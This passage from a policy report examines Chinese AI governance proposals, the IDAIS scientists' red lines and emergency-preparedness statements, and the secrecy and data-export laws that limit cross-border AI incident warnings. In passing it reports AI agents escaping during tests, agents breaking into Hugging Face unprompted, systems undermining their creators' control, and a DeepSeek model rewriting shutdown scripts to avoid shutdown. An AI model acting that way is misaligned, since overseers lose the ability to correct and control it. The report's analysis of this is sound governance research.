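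Chinese policy suggests further reasons, which officials may not have given in their reply. A pause at the frontier could delay the models that ministries are counting on to spread AI through the economy, a goal of the draft five-year plan. A slowdown would also favor whoever was ahead when it began. Greer's remark about export controls matters because China would be agreeing to develop AI more slowly while the United States continued to restrict China's access to chips. Neither side has an accepted way to check whether the other is secretly training a larger model.

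These are serious objections to a joint slowdown, but they do not apply to sharing alerts. One government can tell another that an agent has escaped without giving up any training runs. If anything, a country that intends to continue at full speed needs a warning system more, because it has accepted that dangerous models may be built before the safeguards are ready.

### An offer of cooperation or a bid for influence

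Chinese official media present WAICO as a response to gaps in global AI governance. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) argues that this governance lags far behind the technology, is badly fragmented, and gives developing countries too little say. The last complaint is fair, since most of the early safety institutes belong to rich countries, while people in poorer ones use the same models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

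Basu interprets the same proposals as an attempt to rewrite the norms of AI governance in favour of state control. He expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among friendly countries and then bring their joint position to the UN. China has already done some of the groundwork. It and Zambia chair a group of eighty countries and UN entities on building AI capacity, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI with development and national sovereignty. Basu also suspects that Chinese models exported this way could spread censorship, for example by refusing to discuss the right to protest.

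Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a commercial version of this argument in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They argue that if China's regulatory approach spreads, Chinese companies would find it easier to export their models and American companies would have to spend more to compete.

Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institution, but that was two months before the signing, and the 38 signatures weaken his point. His broader judgement that these countries want to work with several powers at once could still be right, because a government may join WAICO for training and cheap technology without wanting Chinese rules on speech.

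The two interpretations are compatible. Singer and colleagues believe some of the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, and that the leadership probably backs them mainly to gain a place in global discussions. The United States also used its influence over internet governance to promote its own values and companies, as Basu acknowledges, but the internet still worked for other people.

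On risk information, the details support the more sceptical interpretation. Setting standards, training officials and supporting open source all increase China's influence and require little sacrifice. An incident channel would require China to tell other countries about problems at its own companies, and both the Action Plan and WAICO's list of functions leave this undeveloped. If China published a single contact point and promised what it would report there, that would be better evidence of cooperation than another thirty signatures.

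China also did not sign the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed the declaration, which includes shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). China's absence is not strong evidence of its position on such alerts, because the United States, Google and Meta did not sign either.

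Guterres's proposal from the same month would be a harder test for China. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, so refusing the framework would be awkward for Beijing. The oversight would be harder to accept, since independent inspectors might ask to see the test results of a company like Moonshot before China's own regulators had seen them.

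## What Chinese scientists have endorsed in joint statements

China's official proposals don't specify who would warn whom about a dangerous AI system. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists have been more specific in joint statements with Western colleagues. In September 2024, for example, they called for national authorities to handle AI incidents and an international body to connect those authorities.

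That statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists and policy experts. The meetings are *Track II* dialogues, or unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Participants can discuss ideas that diplomats might find too sensitive, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

### How the dialogues work

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. According to the organisers' website, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

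Participants usually discuss a subject for a few days and agree on a statement. At several meetings, they then presented the statement to officials. In Beijing and Shanghai, they met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

| Meeting | Main subject | Some of the Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Cooperation on safety research and governance | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed |
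| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI | The same three signed, with Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie of Zhipu, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of Shanghai AI Laboratory signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Fu Ying signed; Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory attended |
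| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed |

### Red lines in Beijing

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants in Beijing set five limits. An AI system must not:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly agree and assist;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
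- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these limits concern what a system is able to do, so testers could find that a model had crossed one before it harmed anyone. Chinese incident grades, by contrast, depend mostly on damage that has already happened.

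The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Countries could lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules inadequate.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan went further two months later in a *Science* article they co-authored with Bengio, Hinton and others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) argued that regulators should require incident reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that governments must be ready to halt the development of systems with worrying capabilities. Tsinghua published a Chinese translation alongside the English text. The translation keeps the power to halt development, but its list of what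 regulators should require omits incident reporting and whistleblower protection, two of the measures most useful in an emergency. The omission may just be a translator's slip.

### Emergency preparedness in Venice

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, shifted the focus from limits on AI to what governments should do if something goes wrong. It proposed "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions" with two levels.

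Each country would first develop an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. An international body would bring the authorities together and make sure that countries adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The agreements would also cover incident reporting and contingency plans.

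The statement names these five measures but hardly describes them. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Measure | What it could mean in practice | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | A developer tells its national authority that it is training a very large model | How large or capable the model must be |
| Disclosure | The developer hands over the results of its hacking tests | Whether other countries would see them |
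| Tripwires | Training stops if the model copies itself to an outside server | Which results count, and who checks |
| Incident reporting | An authority warns its counterparts that an agent has escaped | Which incidents, how fast and in how much detail |
| Contingency plans | Countries agree in advance how to shut down copies of an agent on each other's servers | Who can activate the plan |

The text says that the authorities would "convene, collaborate on, and commit to implement" incident reporting. This could mean only that each country would set up a system for its own developers, but the signatories probably also intended the authorities to report incidents to one another, because a global contingency plan would be of little use if they didn't exchange warnings.

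The Venice text does not define an incident, which is a bigger gap. The British testers of Kimi K3 could not have told from it whether to notify China, and they might reasonably have decided that a contained escape in a test was not an incident.

The signatories also proposed *early-warning thresholds*, which could help fill this gap. These are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing one of the Beijing red lines. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would need a *safety case*, a detailed argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. Countries could agree that a model crossing a threshold must be reported to its own government, and that a model crossing a red line must be reported to every other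 authority.

The signatories also wanted monitoring after release, including central databases of AI incidents and automated checks that would safely shut down a model used outside its intended conditions. They called for research into ways for one country to verify another's claims without seeing its secrets. Such methods would also matter in an emergency, because a government that receives a warning needs to check whether it is true and complete.

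China would have trouble taking part at present, since it has not clearly given any agency the job that the statement describes.

### Deception in Shanghai and misuse in London

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 says that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Its signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations, red teaming and monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design.

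This matters for the Venice proposal because incident reporting depends on someone noticing the incident, and a developer can't report behaviour that a model has hidden from it.

The London statement of April 2026 is about people who misuse AI. Its signatories expected that within a year, individuals and groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate (full text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

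Several of their requests are more practical than those from Venice. Governments and developers would set thresholds for hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal agreement and not just voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair their systems first. Governments would work with companies to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, including across borders. For open-weight models, developers would filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.

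Z.AI followed a similar sequence when it gradually released GLM-5.3 that August. The London statement may have encouraged this, but giving defenders a head start is also an old practice in software security.

The signatories treated loss of control mainly as a later danger, and thought cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human directing them. A system for sharing signs of attacks would still have helped Hugging Face, but only if it also covered attacks that nobody had ordered.

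Zeng Yi and Tang Jie also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

### The World Internet Conference report

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a proposal from November 2025, came from the World Internet Conference, an organisation much closer to the Chinese state. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi led the work. About 40 experts contributed, including Zhang Linghan, who led the Scholars' Draft of an AI law, and staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

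The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance. The conference is formally an international organisation based in Beijing, and China Daily (2025) lists CNCERT among its founders.

In the Chinese text, Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out that international rules usually take years to negotiate, while AI changes by the month or even the week. They propose a monitoring network through which countries would share information on frontier models' capabilities and on safety incidents, backed by regular joint tests. Only a small group of countries currently takes part in such tests.

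Their boldest idea is a joint emergency response. If somebody discovered a potentially catastrophic risk, countries could quickly suspend dangerous experiments, block a model's deployment, and restrict money and technology going to the project. Experts would discuss routine risks at regular meetings, and the most serious ones could go to heads of government. The United Nations would be at the centre of the system.

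The paper draws on treaties covering other dangers, and one of them has a better trigger for reporting than anything in the Venice statement. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents requires a country to immediately report any accident that could affect radiation safety in other countries. An AI version could require a report whenever an escaped agent might reach foreign computers, even if it had not yet done any damage. The paper also cites the international scale for grading nuclear events. A shared scale for AI would prevent one country from treating an escape as trivial while its neighbour treated it as an emergency.

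Zeng and colleagues' model for the emergency response is weaker. They cite the World Health Organization's emergency committee, which only gives advice, and the WHO cannot order a country to close a laboratory. They do not explain who could order a Chinese or American company to stop an experiment, or what would happen if its government refused.

AI Safety in China suggests the report could influence the CAC's views because the agency has close ties to the conference. However, the official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. The newsletter concludes that experts, not political leaders, still lead the discussion of frontier risks there.

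### Did the statements influence Chinese policy?

Several ideas from the statements also appear in official Chinese documents, but the dates often don't support the conclusion that the documents took them from the scientists.

| Idea | Joint statement | Official Chinese text | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps make malware and weapons | Beijing, March 2024 | TC260's requirements for generative AI, 29 February 2024 | The official text, by less than two weeks |
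| AI that seeks power | Beijing, March 2024 | TC260's framework, version 1.0, 9 September 2024 | The scientists' |
| Registration above a threshold of computing power or capability | Beijing, March 2024 | The same version of the framework | The scientists' |
| Emergency plans and incident reporting | Venice, 8 September 2024 | The same version of the framework | The scientists', by one day |
| Systems for risk warning and response | Venice, 8 September 2024 | Speech by China's UN ambassador, July 2023 | The official text |

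TC260 cannot have based version 1.0 on a statement that came out the day before. Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for early risk warning and emergency response also resembles the Venice statement, but China's UN ambassador had used similar language before the first dialogue. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, the ambassador at the time, calling for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and a "stop button". China's emergency law had used the language of warning and response for even longer.

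Registration is the most plausible case of influence on policy. TC260's wording is close to that of the Beijing statement, and the organisers say Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the statement. But TC260 could have taken the idea from the United States, which had introduced a reporting threshold based on computing power in October 2023.

The World Internet Conference report drew on TC260's framework, which it cites among its sources. It recommends tracing the end use of AI technology, which TC260 had proposed a year earlier.

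The connection to Chinese research is clearer. Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, who signed the Venice statement, also wrote *Towards AI-45° Law* with two co-authors, and it appeared that December. Its "yellow line" works much like the early-warning thresholds, and Shanghai AI Laboratory later built the same idea into its framework for developers. If official standards adopt these lines, researchers will be able to trace at least part of the path from the Venice statement to those standards.

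The scientists may have more influence in private. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi all have leading roles in CnAISDA, and some of its experts can reach senior officials. But Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, is not among the organisers' listed signatories. He has also warned about loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference, so Chinese leaders could have heard the same concerns without reading any of the statements.

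Zhang and colleagues cite the Venice statement, along with Xi's instruction and TC260's Response Guide, as signs of a "broad consensus" that China should prepare for AI emergencies. This reasonably describes the direction of opinion, but it does not show that one text caused another.

### The sceptics and the arms control precedent

The signatories arguably speak only for themselves. Fu Ying left her post as vice-minister years ago, and Yao cannot require companies to report anything. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines, but Zhipu was among the companies that were slow to publish the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. No government appears to have adopted the Venice mechanism.

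Supporters of the dialogues point to the Cold War, when scientists from rival countries helped prepare arms control. In 1957 American, Soviet and Chinese scientists attended the first Pugwash conference, which grew out of a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. At a later one in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept such stations that December, but the two governments could not agree on inspections, so their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

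That history supports a modest case for Track II. The scientists gave negotiators a technical idea they could use, but it didn't settle the political dispute. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the AI dialogues "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". Supporting that claim for emergency response would require finding a provision in an official agreement that negotiators took from the scientists.

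The mechanism for AI safety notifications that the United States proposed to China in September 2026 could provide such a test. Its negotiators will have to decide which events each government must report, how quickly, and with what evidence. The Venice signatories left those details open and could now draft them without waiting for permission from either government.

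## Secrecy and data export law as limits on sharing abroad

Even if China and the United States agreed on which AI incidents to report to each other, an engineer, university scientist or CNCERT official in China would have to consider the laws on state secrets, data security and espionage, as well as the rules on data exports, before sending any information. None of these laws or rules has a specific provision for AI safety warnings.

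### State secrets and work secrets

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024 and in force since that May, applies to every organisation and citizen. Under Article 2, as translated in the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), even an alarming finding is a state secret only if it concerns national security and interests and officials have designated it as one through a legal procedure. The categories in Article 13 include science and technology, foreign affairs and criminal investigations, so an AI incident could fit several.

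Central, provincial and city bodies, and organisations they authorise, have the power to classify information (Article 17). Most private AI companies therefore could not classify their own test results. If a state laboratory without this power thinks a result may be secret, it must first protect the result and then immediately ask a higher body to decide. If the status is unclear, national or provincial secrecy officials decide (Article 25), and the law sets no deadline for them. Results from an already classified project take the project's secrecy level (Article 18).

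Since May 2025, the state secrecy bureau's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025) has required officials to classify as little and as precisely as possible. They work from catalogues that list each field's secret matters. However, Article 15 of the law requires officials to publish the scope of secrets only "within the relevant scope" (在有关范围内), so a company may not be able to check whether a catalogue covers its finding.

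Once information is classified, nobody may mail it abroad or send it over the internet without approved protection (Articles 28 and 29). The comparison in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows that the 2010 version specified which departments could approve giving secrets to foreigners and required a confidentiality agreement. Article 37 of the new version refers only to "relevant state provisions", so the law itself no longer identifies who can give approval.

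Article 36 addresses the risk that harmless pieces of data become secret when combined. For example, one hospital's report that an AI agent entered its network might not be secret, but a list of every Chinese hospital with the same weakness might be.

The 2024 revision also added *work secrets* (Article 64). These are matters that an agency produces or obtains in its work that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. This definition could cover almost any embarrassing incident report. The law leaves the details to separate measures, which the government does not appear to have published.

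Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that work secrets mainly concern government bodies, and that a 2005 law already requires civil servants to keep them. On this reading, the rule would restrict a CNCERT official much more than an engineer at DeepSeek. A company that learned something from a ministry would still have reason to be careful.

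### Important data and foreign authorities

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, separately regulates data that is sensitive but not secret. Under Article 21, regulators draw up catalogues of *important data* by region and sector. The 2025 regulations on network data describe it as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. *Core data* is subject to stricter rules, and mishandling it can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.56 million in 2021) and criminal liability, according to Gibson Dunn (2021).

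Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the provision most likely to affect a warning to a foreign government. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the "competent authority". Gibson Dunn points out that the law does not identify this authority. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) puts the maximum fine at 5 million yuan.

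Whether Article 36 applies depends on who receives the data. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and has no power to punish companies, so it is probably not a law enforcement body. The European Union's AI Office is more likely to count as one, because it enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't enforce laws itself, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (Jones Day, 2021) interprets the article as covering even private foreign parties collecting evidence for a civil lawsuit. A cautious company might therefore seek approval before sending data to any of the three.

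### Data exports since the 2024 relaxation

Companies that want to send important data abroad must first pass a CAC security assessment, which normally takes up to 45 working days after the CAC accepts the application. In March 2024, the CAC's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translated by Hao (2024), narrowed the range of exports that need an assessment.

Article 2 of those rules is the most helpful for sharing AI test results abroad. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company does not need an assessment for important data unless a regulator has notified it, or announced publicly, that the data is important. Article 3 also exempts data produced in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A table of scores from a hacking test would usually qualify.

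Incident logs are harder to send because they often identify people. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a clinic's booking system and the clinic wants to send the logs to a foreign security team:

- If the logs contain 40,000 patients' names and phone numbers, the clinic can send them without an assessment, because Legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* puts the limit for ordinary personal information at 100,000 people a year (Article 5).
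- If they also contain 6,000 patients' diagnoses, which are sensitive, the clinic needs a standard contract with the recipient or a certification, according to thresholds set out by Deloitte.
- If they contain 40,000 diagnoses, the clinic needs a CAC assessment.

The clinic could avoid most of this by removing everything that identifies a patient. Article 5 also exempts personal information that someone must send abroad in an emergency to protect people's lives, health or property. This exemption could allow a same-day transfer during an attack, but it does not cover important data.

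Operators of critical infrastructure cannot use the 100,000-person exemption, and their regulators have been adding rules. In June 2026 the transport ministry issued *交通运输数据安全管理办法* (2026), which applies to operators of critical road and waterway systems, among others. Under it, provincial transport departments work with cyberspace, police and state security authorities, so a port that wanted to tell foreigners about an attack might have to satisfy all of them. Since August 2026, separate measures reported by Huanqiu have required every organisation that handles important data to assess its risks each year.

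### The Counter-Espionage Law

The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in April 2023, is the hardest of these laws to predict. Article 4(3), as translated in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), covers illegally providing state secrets, intelligence or any other data "related to national security or interests". That phrase has no clear limit. A report that a Chinese model can attack power grids plainly concerns national security, but even a report that only embarrasses a leading Chinese company might concern national interests.

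The word "illegally" should protect a sender who has complied with the secrecy and data laws. But the Ministry of State Security investigates these cases, and its minister writes about AI mostly in terms of foreign enemies. A scientist who knows of a dangerous model therefore faces little legal risk by keeping quiet, but a small chance of a very serious accusation if they email a foreign government about it.

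These laws have not stopped Chinese researchers from publishing worrying findings about AI models. Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off, and Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its tests of dangerous capabilities. The laws probably matter more for information that is urgent, unpublished and meant for a foreign government.

### Model weights and the October 2026 export rules

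In October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. CSET has translated the July 2025 list that they want to revise. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), companies must already register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license its use there. They must identify the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose. The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

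ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on core data and restrict exports of those trained on important data. It also reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration within a week of the announcement.

A foreign institute that wanted to test an unreleased Chinese model could ask for its weights, but sending them would probably count as licensing technology abroad. The developer could more easily let the institute send questions to the model over the internet, which a ministry spokesman told Xinhua would fall outside the export controls. The institute would learn less this way, since it could not try retraining the model for harmful uses.

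The draft could also restrict testing tools. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. A laboratory may need both to measure how well a model can hack. The spokesman promised near-instant approval for open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. He also called for countries to address loss of control together, but did not list safety warnings or test results among the exports that would get near-instant approval.

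China's policy on open weights may change again. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

### What a company or agency could send

The answers in this table are judgements based on the texts above. They assume that nobody has classified the information.

| Information | Likely answer | Main rules | What is uncertain |
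|---|---|---|---|
| A public warning that names a model and its danger | A company can send it freely, but an agency must review it first | State Secrets Law, Article 35 | Whether officials would see it as harming national interests |
| A test result | Usually free to send, but needs approval if it goes to a foreign enforcement body | 2024 data export rules, Articles 2 and 3; Data Security Law, Article 36 | Whether a safety institute is an enforcement body, and whether regulators will list such results as important data |
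| A description of an unpublished flaw | Likely barred for software, except to the product's maker | 2021 vulnerability rules | Whether a jailbreak or a tendency to deceive counts as a flaw |
| Model weights | Free if already public; otherwise registration now and possibly a licence or ban later | October 2026 notice and draft list | The final list, and whether a loan for testing counts as an export |
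| Incident logs with personal data | Free below the thresholds or in some emergencies; otherwise needs a contract, certification or assessment | 2024 data export rules, Articles 5, 7 and 8 | Whether the logs also contain important data |
| An event in critical infrastructure | Needs approval, and technical details are likely barred | Data Security Law, Articles 31 and 36; State Secrets Law, Article 36 | Whether the operator could send the bare fact that an attack had happened |

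### A same-day warning about a biological weapon

Suppose a private laboratory in Shanghai published an open-weight model in the spring. In December, its testers find that a retrained version of the model gives novices real help in producing a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory wants to warn the safety institutes in London and Washington and the EU's AI Office that same day.

The laboratory first has to determine whether the finding is a state secret. It probably isn't if the laboratory paid for the tests itself and no agency has classified the result. A university that did the same work under a classified government contract would have to ask permission before sharing the finding abroad.

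The export rules are unlikely to block a short warning, because the weights are already public and the message contains no personal data. A regulator could later decide that the finding is important data because it concerns public health, but the 2024 rules do not require an assessment unless a regulator has already identified it as important.

A full test report would be riskier because it might include the model's instructions for growing the pathogen, which could fall under China's separate export controls on dual-use goods and technology. The laboratory should leave those instructions out anyway, since they would be dangerous if somebody intercepted the message.

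The message could therefore be very short, containing the model and version, the finding that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon, the testers' level of confidence, and a telephone number. The laboratory could probably send this to London lawfully. The legality of sending it to Washington is a little less certain, and sending it to Brussels might require approval under Article 36.

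The laboratory's lawyer may not be satisfied with "probably" and would also have to weigh the Counter-Espionage Law. China's Biosecurity Law leaves official announcements of major biological risks to government departments. The lawyer would likely advise calling a ministry first, but no published rule specifies which ministry should take the call or how quickly it must answer. If the laboratory called late on a Friday, the institutes might hear nothing until the following week.

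A public announcement would avoid some of these legal problems, because the laboratory would not be passing private information to a foreign government. But it would be more dangerous, because potential attackers would also learn which model to download.

Before contacting any government, the laboratory could ask Hugging Face and other hosting sites to take the model down. It would need to tell them only that the model was unsafe. A takedown could stop many new downloads on the first day, but it would not affect existing copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public.

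### Ways to make warnings easier

Governments could agree in advance on a minimal alert like the laboratory's short message. The nuclear accident convention that Zeng Yi and colleagues cite is a useful precedent because it requires countries to report an accident before anyone can fully explain it. An AI alert could have five or six fixed fields that exclude prompts, personal data and attack methods. But the recipient could not check the claim without more evidence, so the two sides would need a second, slower procedure for sharing details.

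A designated state channel would address the approval problem. The laboratory would send its alert to one Chinese office, which would clear it and pass it on, perhaps through the notification mechanism that the United States proposed in September 2026. But the office could delay a warning that embarrassed a Chinese company, or let the intelligence services study it first. A time limit would help. For example, the laboratory could be allowed to send the minimal alert itself if the office did not object within six hours.

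Chinese regulators could also approve some safety data for export in advance. They do not appear to have proposed this for AI, but they have done something similar in free trade zones, which can list the data that needs approval and let companies export the rest. The October 2026 export policy also promises automatic licences for restricted technology needed in public health emergencies. Xinhua reports that promise in its passage on biomedicine, so it may not cover AI.

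The CAC could not approve safety data for sharing abroad in advance on its own. Although it can relax its own export rules, it cannot declassify another agency's secrets or promise that the Ministry of State Security will not open an espionage case. A joint notice from the CAC, the secrecy bureau and the Ministry of State Security would be much more reassuring. The notice should also identify the authority that can give approval under Article 36.

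Foreign governments would also have to clear their own warnings before sharing them. Britain's *National Security Act 2023* makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to disclose "protected information" in certain cases involving a foreign power. The term covers information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect the country's safety or interests. An unpublished British test of a model's ability to attack power grids could easily qualify.

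Unlike Article 4(3) of China's Counter-Espionage Law, the British offence applies only if the person knows, or ought to know, that the purpose is prejudicial to Britain's safety or interests. An authorised warning to Beijing about an escaped AI agent should therefore be lawful, but a British tester would still need someone senior to authorise it the same day.
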